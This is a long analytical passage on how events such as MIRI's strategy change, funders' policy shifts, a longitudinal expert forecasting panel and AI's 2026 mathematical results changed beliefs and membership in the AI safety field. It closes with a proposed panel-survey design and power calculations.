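MIRI's leaders had changed their beliefs long before January 2024. In December 2020 they wrote that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they started to scale back. MIRI began moving into communication and governance in 2023. That autumn it changed its chief executive, and the outgoing leadership described years of low morale and few hopeful paths. A study that dated the shock to January 2024 would find much of its effect before that date.

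MIRI's strategy statement from that month gives two main reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because the models behind ChatGPT, and then GPT-4, were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found politicians and the public much more willing to listen than before. MIRI's change of strategy was partly a delayed effect of ChatGPT's launch, so the two can't be treated as separate shocks.

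The statement suggests that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about research and more hopeful about governments, and that on balance they thought the situation looked slightly less bleak than a year earlier. An outsider might still read the new strategy as a sign that MIRI's estimate of the danger had risen, but a change of strategy shows only that leaders have revised their view of which plan is best. Their overall probability of catastrophe may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

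Not everyone at MIRI agreed, either. Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, added a dissenting note to the statement. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were needed more than public appeals. A poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023 also found a wide range of timelines. The median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person estimating 52. If ten people had answered, that person leaving MIRI would have cut the mean to 10.4 years.

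The biggest loss of staff came at the end of June 2024, when the Agent Foundations team left. The team studied the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, including how such a system could trust a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had set it up but no longer expected such work to produce results in time. According to MIRI, its leaders considered giving the team a new focus or letting it continue as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

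Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) of being out of work for a little over a month without a grant, and asked readers for monthly donations. Demski planned to continue the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. Like the OpenAI researchers who moved to Anthropic, Demski had left an employer but stayed in the field. But Demski had no new salary, and a researcher in that position may have to leave the field later if no funder steps in. A survey in July 2024 would have been too early to record such an exit.

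Meanwhile MIRI was hiring different kinds of people. MIRI (2025) reported that by late 2025 it had a communications team of about seven and a governance team working on matters such as a draft international agreement, and that it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its spending had peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, and fallen to $5.4 million in 2022. By 2025 it was back to about $7.1 million, but the money now paid for a different kind of work and largely for people with other skills.

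The new strategy also filters applicants by belief. Someone who thinks a worldwide shutdown would be a mistake can do good mathematical research, but would struggle to write appeals for a shutdown. Views within MIRI could therefore become more uniform with each round of hiring, even if nobody there changes their mind.

Its supporters changed as well. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) counts about 350 donors to its first fundraiser in six years, 155 returning and 195 new. The returning donors gave 62% of the money. These figures don't show how many earlier donors stayed away because they preferred the research, which a study of the change in strategy would need to measure. A slump in cryptocurrencies had also hurt some past donors.

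### When strategy follows belief

This makes it easy to mistake the cause of a new strategy for its effect. In a hypothetical organisation, 5 leaders and 15 other staff all put the probability of catastrophe at 40%. After a new AI model appears, the leaders move to 60% and the staff to 50%, for an average of 52.5%. Six months later the leaders close a research team and five of the staff leave, which raises the average only slightly, to 53.3%.

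Surveys taken only before the model appeared and after the closure would show a rise of more than 13 points and make the closure look dramatic, though it contributed less than one point. Another survey between the two events would have separated their effects, but an organisation rarely knows in advance that it will want one. MIRI's autumn 2023 poll came at nearly the right time, after GPT-4 and before the announcement. If MIRI still knows who answered, it could ask the same people again, including those who left in June 2024. However, the poll covered timelines, and the dispute inside MIRI was more about which kind of work could still help.

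A team's closure is closer to exogenous for its members, who did not choose it. But leaders tend to close the team whose approach they have stopped believing in, and its members are likely to still believe in that approach. Comparing them with colleagues who kept their jobs would therefore compare optimists about the research with pessimists. Agent Foundations researchers at universities or working independently would make a better comparison group, because they presumably had similar hopes for the work and did not lose a salary that June. There are so few of them that the comparison would produce case histories more than statistics.

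Staff may also see a decision coming. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 engaging with the process that ended the team, so any survey that spring would have reached people who already feared for their jobs. Outside applicants usually get less warning, so we would probably learn more from a study of people who applied to 80,000 Hours than from one of staff at any of these organisations, even though the applicants had seen the same progress in AI that persuaded the charity's leaders.

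### Whom Open Philanthropy would fund

A funder can change the membership of many organisations at once by changing its rules. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) distributed. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would withdraw from a handful of sub-causes and not enter new ones in the near term.

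Open Philanthropy described the change as limited, saying that the affected areas made up less than 5% of annual grantmaking and that Good Ventures expected to give more overall in the areas it kept. It apologised to the affected grantees and warned that relying so heavily on a single funder was a risk for the fields it supported. It gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as an example of work that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Moskovitz added that grants took attention and worry as well as money, and that these were limited too.

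Critics thought the rule was broader in practice. One, whose own organisation had lost funding, said Good Ventures was excluding organisations as well as topics, so a group with one project in an unwanted area could lose support for all its work. The critic said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this. The critic also believed that right-of-centre AI policy work could not get funding, and listed MIRI and many early figures in AI safety as no longer able to get funding for the work they thought most important.

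That list was mostly a prediction of what would happen if people applied, not a record of rejections. A researcher at an AI company replied that several founders of the field had jobs at companies or in government and did not need grants. In June 2026, MIRI announced that Moskovitz had given it $10 million early that year, more than it spent in all of 2025. The gift does not prove the critic wrong about 2024, since Moskovitz may have changed course, and a personal gift need not follow the same rules as a grant that Open Philanthropy recommends. But it does show that a prediction about who can get money may not hold two years later.

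A funder's rule can change the field's average belief about AI even if the rule has nothing to do with those beliefs. If a funder avoids people who make controversial statements, and people who expect catastrophe make more of them, the most worried people will find it harder to earn a living in the field. The average estimated probability of catastrophe among those in paid work would then fall without anyone becoming more optimistic. If people who expect to be rejected don't apply, the funder's records would understate the effect.

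Grantees who fear for their funding may keep their views to themselves. Moskovitz accepted that the decisions seemed to have had a chilling effect, but replied that this had not been the aim. If people soften their answers in a survey that names them, they will appear to have updated even though neither beliefs nor membership have changed. Anonymous answers would reduce this problem, but researchers need to link each person's answers over time, so they would have to use a private code that neither the funder nor the employer could trace.

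Good Ventures later partly reversed the policy, and by October 2025 it was open again to research on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The reversal gives researchers a better test than a single change would. If the funder's money decided who could stay, the number of people working on digital minds should have dipped after the 2024 announcement and recovered after the reversal, compared with similar topics that Good Ventures had funded throughout. A steady rise across both dates would suggest that other money, or people's own interest, had mattered more.

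## The expert panel that was running during the advances of 2025 and 2026

At OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and MIRI, hardly anyone had recorded what individual staff believed before the strategy changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying the same people regularly, before anyone knows which event will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

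*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute plans to ask them five or six questions roughly once a month for at least three years. Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

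The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. Most of the early losses therefore came from people who completed only one survey.

Murphy and colleagues sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel is not a sample of the AI safety field. People with ties to EA, which the researchers took to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. People close to the field were therefore more than twice as likely as others to take part. When the researchers gave them less weight, to match their share of the invitations, the overall results hardly changed.

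### The same people nine months apart

In the first wave, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

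Panellists gave a probability to each level. If $p_k$ is the probability someone gives to level $k$, their expected level is

$$\sum_k k\,p_k.$$

A person who assigns 50% probability to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. Moving 20 percentage points from any level to the next one up raises the expected level by 0.2.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

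| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes happened because panelists updated their beliefs. Each average covers the same people on both dates, so differences in who responded cannot explain them. The surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT did not link individuals' responses, so they could only show that updating was the likely explanation.

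The average change was small compared with how much individuals moved. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people remember how they divided their probabilities nine months earlier. If the changes are roughly bell-shaped, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The panel has only about 60 superforecasters, so at least about 200 of the 264 participants must be experts, and their average change should be accurate to within about 0.12 points. The rise of 0.20 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

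The level each person rated most likely changed more visibly. The share of matched experts who gave the highest probability to "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, "technology of the century" replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common first choice. These figures overstate the change, because a small move on one level, such as from 36% to 34%, can switch someone's first choice.

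The result applies only to people who kept answering. The 264 make up about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. If about a third of the experts were missing, and they had lowered their forecasts by 0.4 points on average, the average forecast of the original group of experts would not have changed. Nothing suggests that they did, but someone who has concluded that AI is overrated may well lose interest in forecasting it every month.

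### Many possible causes

AI kept beating the panel's short-term forecasts between the two surveys. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that four earlier models together had already solved three.

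There was a similar surprise during the second survey. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Few people can have answered after that, so comparing early and late responses would show very little.

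As with the surveys around the launch of ChatGPT, two measurements cannot show which of these events changed people's minds. The passage of time alone should, if anything, have lowered the forecasts slightly, because AI had nine fewer months to transform society by 2040.

Belonging to the panel may also have changed people's views. The institute publishes its results, so panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points. The superforecasters may have learned more from the year's progress because they had expected less of it, or they may have read the experts' forecasts and moved towards them. Members of the public answered the same surveys and their forecasts barely changed, which suggests that answering repeatedly doesn't by itself raise forecasts. But they spent a median of only 29 minutes on each survey,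 compared with 90 for the superforecasters.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Another question from the first wave would be much harder to use in a before-and-after comparison. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

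A critic objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be sure what AI will be like in 2030 and expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid progress. Another might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both would predict an average share of 23%, though only the first is certain about AI's future. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

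Another disadvantage of using predicted votes to measure updating is that they depend on who will be on the panel in 2030. A panellist who expects sceptics to drop out should predict more votes for rapid progress, even if their own view of AI hasn't changed.

The same critic thought the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, since it had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. People who expected less had no separate option. A researcher at the institute replied that people were choosing the scenario that fit best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to make this clearer in the report. That answers the logical objection, but calling that much progress "slow" may still have influenced what people considered normal. Some of the panel's later forecasts depend on these scenarios, though the impact question does not.

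### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

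By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. On 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of the formally verified proof a moment of enormous historic significance.

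These results were a sharper shock than the steady progress of the previous year. Like the launch of ChatGPT, they gave people new information about AI without taking away anyone's job. But they came out on several dates over eleven weeks, so people had already heard about Navier–Stokes when the Riemann proof came out. Anthropic also listed its shares in November. Some AI company staff probably knew of the results before the public did, and at least 20 of the panel's experts worked at one of five leading AI companies.

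The panel's earlier forecasts show how unexpected the results were. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been even more doubtful. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

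Some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI. The prize rules require a solution to appear in a journal and then survive a two-year review, and several panellists argued that this ruled out a prize by 2027 or even 2030. Other panellists anticipated the result. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

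To see whether the results changed people's minds, we would need the same panellists' answers from before and after. The institute ran these waves before the first announcement:

| Wave | Dates | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | AI's impact by 2040, speed of progress |
| 2 | 18 August–15 September 2025 | Millennium problems and other science |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Use of AI and its social effects |
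| 4 | 20 November–20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5–7 | Between waves 4 and 8 | Security, the economy, robotics |
| 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | AI's impact by 2040 again, dates for AGI |
| 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Catastrophes and other harms |
| 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | Health, wealth and other benefits |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the last of the ten waves, which closed two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. All ten therefore provide only "before" data. The institute planned to continue every month and to start repeating old questions in the second year, so any wave from the autumn could provide "after" data if it repeated a suitable question.

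The Millennium question would no longer be suitable, because almost everyone would now give a high probability simply from having read the news. The impact question would work better, because nobody knows the answer yet and many panellists have already answered it twice. If their forecasts rose much faster after September than in the nine months to May, that would be fairly good evidence that the mathematics had changed their minds.

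The ninth wave is the best baseline for beliefs about danger. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their answer at 2% by 2050. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 1% if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid.

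These separate forecasts are useful because a person can become more worried without thinking AI any more dangerous at a given speed. Suppose a panellist gives the two conditional answers above, ignores the possibility of moderate progress, and puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%. Their overall estimate is 2%. If the mathematics persuades them that rapid progress has a 60% chance, the estimate rises to

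$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 1\% = 3.4\%.$$

Repeating all the questions would show whether panellists had changed their minds about the speed of AI, its danger at each speed, or both.

The 2025 forecasts also give a rough measure of each expert's exposure to the shock. A quarter of the experts had put the chance of an AI contribution by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter had put it at about 10% or less. The results should have surprised the doubters more, so their other forecasts should have moved further. A researcher would have to exclude people who had doubted only that the prize review would finish in time, and might be able to identify them from the written reasons panellists give for their forecasts.

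### Two people who changed their forecasts

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours joined the panel in August 2025 and has published some of the forecasts. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers. The best AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

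Todd had already noticed some of these errors well before the autumn. The early forecasts were based on the assumption that progress might slow to its earlier rate, which Todd reports correcting by the end of 2025. If other panellists did the same, part of their reaction to AI's progress in mathematics came before September, and a study of the autumn alone would miss it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a more sudden change of view on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. The Riemann proof was announced a week later, so the announcement cannot have contributed to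 the change.

Patel's case is a clear example of updating, with a date and a stated cause. But it doesn't show how common such changes were. People who saw the same results and kept their old forecasts had much less reason to write about it, so a collection of public announcements would exaggerate how many people changed theirs. Patel's update was also about timelines, not the level of danger.

### An audience before and after a talk

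In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard event in March 2026 the same question twice in one evening, which helps identify the cause of any change in their answers. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

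About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who responded both times. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

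The polling was anonymous, and Kestin and Soares say they collected no identifying information. In their account of the method, they don't explain how they linked each person's two answers. The polling software may have recognised people's phones. The links were probably right for most people, because 61% appeared to choose the same one of seven ranges both times, and that figure would have been far lower if most links were wrong.

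Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They might have left early because the talk did not convince them, but they would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise among everyone else.

Little else could have changed the audience's answers in about an hour, so the event very probably did. Their beliefs may have changed less than their answers, because people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously, and this speaker was also one of the study's authors. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the effect may have faded.

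The effect was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 10 self-described experts are too few to show that experts become less worried. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new and persuasive arguments might have realised how little they had known, which would exaggerate the pattern.

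Still, arguments plausibly have less effect on people who have already heard them. Most members of the AI safety field would belong in the bottom two rows, so a widely read book or famous speech might change their minds very little. Its main effect on the field's average could come later, through newcomers it had persuaded.

The audience's first answers also suggest how much selection can matter. Before Soares spoke, their mean was already 50.5%, compared with 16% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. This 34-point gap is more than five times the change during the event. Part of it comes from the assumption of unimpeded development and the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are also unusual.

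### People who are not on the panel

A fixed panel cannot show who joins the AI safety field. Someone who takes a safety job in 2027 because of the Riemann proof is unlikely to be one of the 339 experts. By rough counts, people who had joined since 2022 made up at least 64% of the field by 2025. Even if a panel had enrolled every member in 2022, kept them all, and measured perfectly how their beliefs changed, it could still have missed most of the people whose beliefs made up the field's average in 2025.

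The panel's drop-out figures do not show who leaves the field, either, because an economist who stops answering may still study AI, and a policy researcher who moves to an unrelated job can keep filling in surveys for about $167 each. Answers from people who have left the field would be valuable, because surveys of the field usually lose people when they leave. The institute asks experts for their main affiliation when they enrol. If it asked again each year, it could tell whether panellists who left AI work had changed their forecasts before or after leaving.

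A few panellists may also move from economics or ordinary AI research into AI safety. The panel would have recorded their beliefs before they joined the field, which almost no other source does. But the panel has only a few hundred experts, so there would probably be too few of these entrants to estimate how newcomers in general affect the field's average beliefs.

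## What the cases share and how to study the next shock

Few of these shocks happened while a survey like the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was already running. The table compares the main shocks. A shock's timing counts as exogenous if it did not depend on what people in AI safety believed about AI.

| Shock | Date | Exogenous timing? | Bears directly on beliefs about AI? | Bears directly on membership? | Individuals linked? | Leavers followed? |
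|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX collapse | 11 November 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, through lost grants | Some, but not on AI | No |
| Launch of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Yes, outside OpenAI | Yes | Only later, through recruitment | No | Some invited, none linked |
| OpenAI board crisis | 17 November 2023 | Partly | No, mostly on trust in OpenAI | Yes | No | Only by the press |
| MIRI's turn to communication | January 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
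| Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes | 2024 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI | March 2025 | No | No | Yes, through recruitment | No | No |
| AI's results in mathematics | From 8 September 2026 | Yes, outside AI companies | Yes | Not yet | Yes, but no later answers published | Only if they stay on the panel |

No one has published data on any of these cases that link individuals' answers about AI from before and after the shock and include answers from people who left.

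Each shock, including ChatGPT and the FTX collapse, first changed either beliefs about AI or membership in the field, which is convenient for research. But only the FTX collapse clearly came from outside the field and also pushed people out of it. The other shocks that directly changed membership were decisions by people in or close to the field.

AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities and 80,000 Hours may still hold records that could fill some of these gaps. But researchers can't recover what someone thought in the week they resigned, because an answer given four years later will be influenced by what that person has learned since.

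These are also the events that people in the field remember as turning points. A bankruptcy or product launch that changed nothing would not be on the list, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often shocks change a field.

### Nineteen days between two shocks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. Suppose a yearly survey had found that the field's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose by 5 percentage points between the summers of 2022 and 2023. That rise would combine the effect of the collapse, the effect of ChatGPT and any change that would have happened anyway. A larger sample would measure the total more precisely but would not separate the three.

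More frequent surveys, or the dated answers to the EA Survey, could help to separate quick reactions to the collapse from quick reactions to the chatbot's release. But many effects of the collapse took longer to appear. The Cambridge student whose grant never arrived did not leave until February, two months after the chatbot's release, and other grantees were probably still deciding then.

Differences in exposure can also help separate the shocks. A philosopher living on a Future Fund grant lost an income that November but may have had no professional interest in language models. ChatGPT was directly relevant to the work of a language-model researcher on a university salary, who lost nothing to FTX.

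Comparing only these two kinds of people can't separate the effects of the two shocks. Suppose the philosophers' average estimate rises by 3 points over six months and the language-model researchers' by 9. The gap could be because ChatGPT alarmed people who worked on such systems, or because losing a grant made people less worried. Adding people exposed to neither shock and people exposed to both makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

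| Average change in estimate | No FTX money | FTX grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Works outside language-model research | +4 | +3 |
| Works on language models | +9 | +8 |

In this invented example, grantees rose 1 point less than non-grantees in the same line of work, and language-model researchers rose 5 points more than other people with the same funding. Most of the 6-point gap is therefore associated with research topic. The 4-point rise among people with little exposure to either shock remains unexplained. It could come from the news about FTX, from ChatGPT, which anybody could try, or from something else.

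Exposure to ChatGPT is also harder to define than the loss of a grant, because language-model researchers who were already familiar with similar systems may have been the least surprised. The two rows could then look alike even if ChatGPT had changed many minds. Forecasts made before the release would measure exposure better than research topic does.

Researchers could compare departures across the same four groups. If grantees left more often than non-grantees regardless of what they worked on, the loss of money or the scandal would be a more likely cause than ChatGPT. Researchers would then need bounds like Lee's to compare the beliefs of those who remained.

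### A study that is already running

These comparisons need survey answers from before the event, and nobody knows when the next shock will come. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the unexpected-event design with a panel. A study of AI safety could do the same by surveying a fixed group of people regularly and waiting for a shock.

The organisers would first fix a list of members. It might contain all research and policy staff at certain organisations, all current grantees of certain funders, and recent authors at certain workshops, whether or not they identify with AI safety. Nobody would come off the list for changing jobs. The organisers should also check from public sources where each person works, so that they don't count everyone who stops answering as having left the field.

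The questionnaire should take about five minutes. It could ask for a timeline, a probability of catastrophe (overall, if AI progress is slow, and if it is rapid), and how far the person trusts the field's leading organisations. If the organisers split the list into four random batches and invite one each week, everyone answers monthly but some answers arrive every week. In November 2022, two full weekly batches could have answered between the bankruptcy and the launch of ChatGPT. The batches have to be random, and Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, warn against forming them by people's characteristics, for instance by inviting the hardest-to-reach people first.

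People who answer every month may repeat their last answer out of habit. If a shock raised everyone's estimate by 5 points but a fifth of respondents repeated their last answer, the measured average rise would be only 4 points. Bertoli and colleagues propose a design that avoids this. Each person fills in one questionnaire before the event and a different one after it, with the order of the two chosen at random, so nobody answers the same question twice.

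In the paper's simulations where a fifth of respondents repeated their earlier answers, an ordinary panel was the better choice with 1,000 people, and the new design became more reliable at around 3,500. AI safety has too few people for that, so an ordinary panel suits the field better. The new design also works only when people know the event's date in advance.

Panels also lose people. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) mentions an American election study with monthly interviews that lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year. The paper points out that researchers cannot tell from the panel's own answers whether such losses have biased the results. Its remedy is a refreshment sample, a new random sample of people who answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel.

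They tested this on simulated data in which people's later answers affected whether they dropped out. A model that assumed dropping out depended only on background and earlier answers estimated one quantity at 0.54, when its true value was 0.30. A second model, which used the refreshment sample to relax this assumption, estimated it at 0.30. The second model still assumed that a given later answer changes the odds of dropping out by the same factor whatever the person had answered before. That assumption could fail in AI safety if, for example, losing confidence in the danger makes moderates quit but not people who were once certain of it.

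Deng and colleagues assume a population with fixed membership, but AI safety keeps gaining people. The organisers would therefore need two new samples after a shock. They could get the first by holding back a random fifth of the original list and contacting those people only after the shock. Their answers would help show whether dropout or repeated questioning had distorted the panel's results. The second sample would be people who joined after the organisers fixed the list, and would show how much these entrants had moved the field's average.

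New recruits should not simply replace people who drop out. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) analyses an online panel in which 904 of 4,207 people had dropped out by the second wave. They had been less numerate than those who stayed. Deng and colleagues cite research finding that replacements tend to resemble the people who keep answering. A panel that replaced its drop-outs could therefore keep its size while becoming steadily less like the original group.

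Researchers should keep asking people who leave the field the same questions, and also ask when they decided to leave, since that may be months before their last day at work.

The organisers should also record each person's exposure before a shock, including what share of their income comes from each funder, how many months of funding they have left, what they work on and which AI systems they use. If the organisers wait until after a scandal, people might play down their ties to a disgraced donor.

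### A plan for an unknown event

Anyone who looks for a jump in monthly answers to several questions will eventually find one. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. The usual methods gave false positives at more than twice the intended rate of 5%, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during a survey and opinions were already drifting.

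The proposed correction uses the false-positive rate in the particular setting. Researchers running a monthly panel could estimate that rate from periods in which nothing much happens. If the average often moves by 2 points from month to month in those periods, a 2-point move after a bankruptcy is weak evidence that the bankruptcy had an effect.

Publishing the analysis plan before the event would also limit researchers' freedom to pick a striking result. Clemens and Strain note that economists have rarely used such plans outside experiments, though they followed one themselves in a four-year study of minimum wages and employment. Governments usually announce minimum wage increases in advance, so economists know what they are planning for, whereas a plan for AI safety would have to cover events that nobody has thought of.

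The organisers could instead set a rule for what counts as a shock. They might commit to studying any closure that removes at least 5% of the field's funding, and any AI achievement that the panel's median forecast had given less than a 10% chance of happening that year. They would also name the main question, the groups they will compare and the date they will stop counting answers as reactions to the event.

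### How large the study must be

A study is usually considered able to detect an effect if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) when the effect is real. In a reasonably large sample, the true effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose the organisers can link the answers of 300 people, and individual changes in the probability of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 15 points. The smallest average change they can detect is

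$$2.8 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

Comparing people who were exposed to a shock with people who were not takes a much larger effect. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre known for experiments on poverty, gives the formula. With $N$ people, of whom a share $P$ were exposed, the smallest detectable difference is

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{P(1-P)} \times \frac{15^2}{N}},$$

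which is about 4.9 points for two groups of 150. That is twice the figure for the whole panel, because each group has half as many people and the errors in both averages count.

The smallest detectable difference is lowest, at 4.9 points, when the two groups are equal in size. If only 40 of the 300 had held FTX grants, it would be 7.1 points. Colleagues also tend to think alike, so a shock that hits whole organisations gives less information than one that hits the same number of unconnected people. If each organisation has 10 people in the panel and a tenth of the variation in their changes is between organisations, J-PAL's adjustment raises the figure for equal groups from 4.9 to 6.7 points.

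| Comparison | Smallest detectable change or difference |
|---|---|
| 300 linked people, before and after | 2.4 points |
| Two separate samples of 300, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points | 5.7 points |
| 150 exposed and 150 unexposed people | 4.9 points |
| The same, if the shock hits whole organisations of 10 | 6.7 points |
| 40 exposed and 260 unexposed people | 7.1 points |
| 30 leavers, before and after | 7.7 points |

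With 300 respondents, linking people's answers more than halves the smallest detectable change, even though separate samples would involve twice as many people. But a study this size would be of little use for detecting small effects of exposure. In the invented example, it might just detect the 5-point difference between language-model researchers and others, if the two groups were equal in size. Detecting the 1-point effect of losing a grant would take about 7,000 people, more than six times the field's full-time staff in 2025.

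Organisers who cannot find more people can survey the same people more often. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, shows that repeated measurements at short intervals average out noise when answers fluctuate a lot. If half the variance in people's changes comes from picking a slightly different number each time, averaging three waves before the shock and three after it would reduce the smallest detectable change from 2.4 to 2.0 points. But in late 2022, three monthly waves after the FTX bankruptcy would have run well past the launch of ChatGPT, so averaging them would have gained precision only by mixing the two shocks.

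The figure of 15 points is a guess. The panel can detect an average change as small as 3.2 points if the true figure is 20, or 1.6 points if it is 10. Two waves in a quiet period would give a better estimate of the figure.

Recruitment may be the hardest part. To have 300 people left after losing 36%, the organisers must start with about 470, or 43% of the estimated full-time staff in 2025. At the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 165 people would join. People in AI safety are probably keener to answer questions about AI risk than the people invited to that survey, but the organisers would likely still need to pay participants well and get help from their employers.

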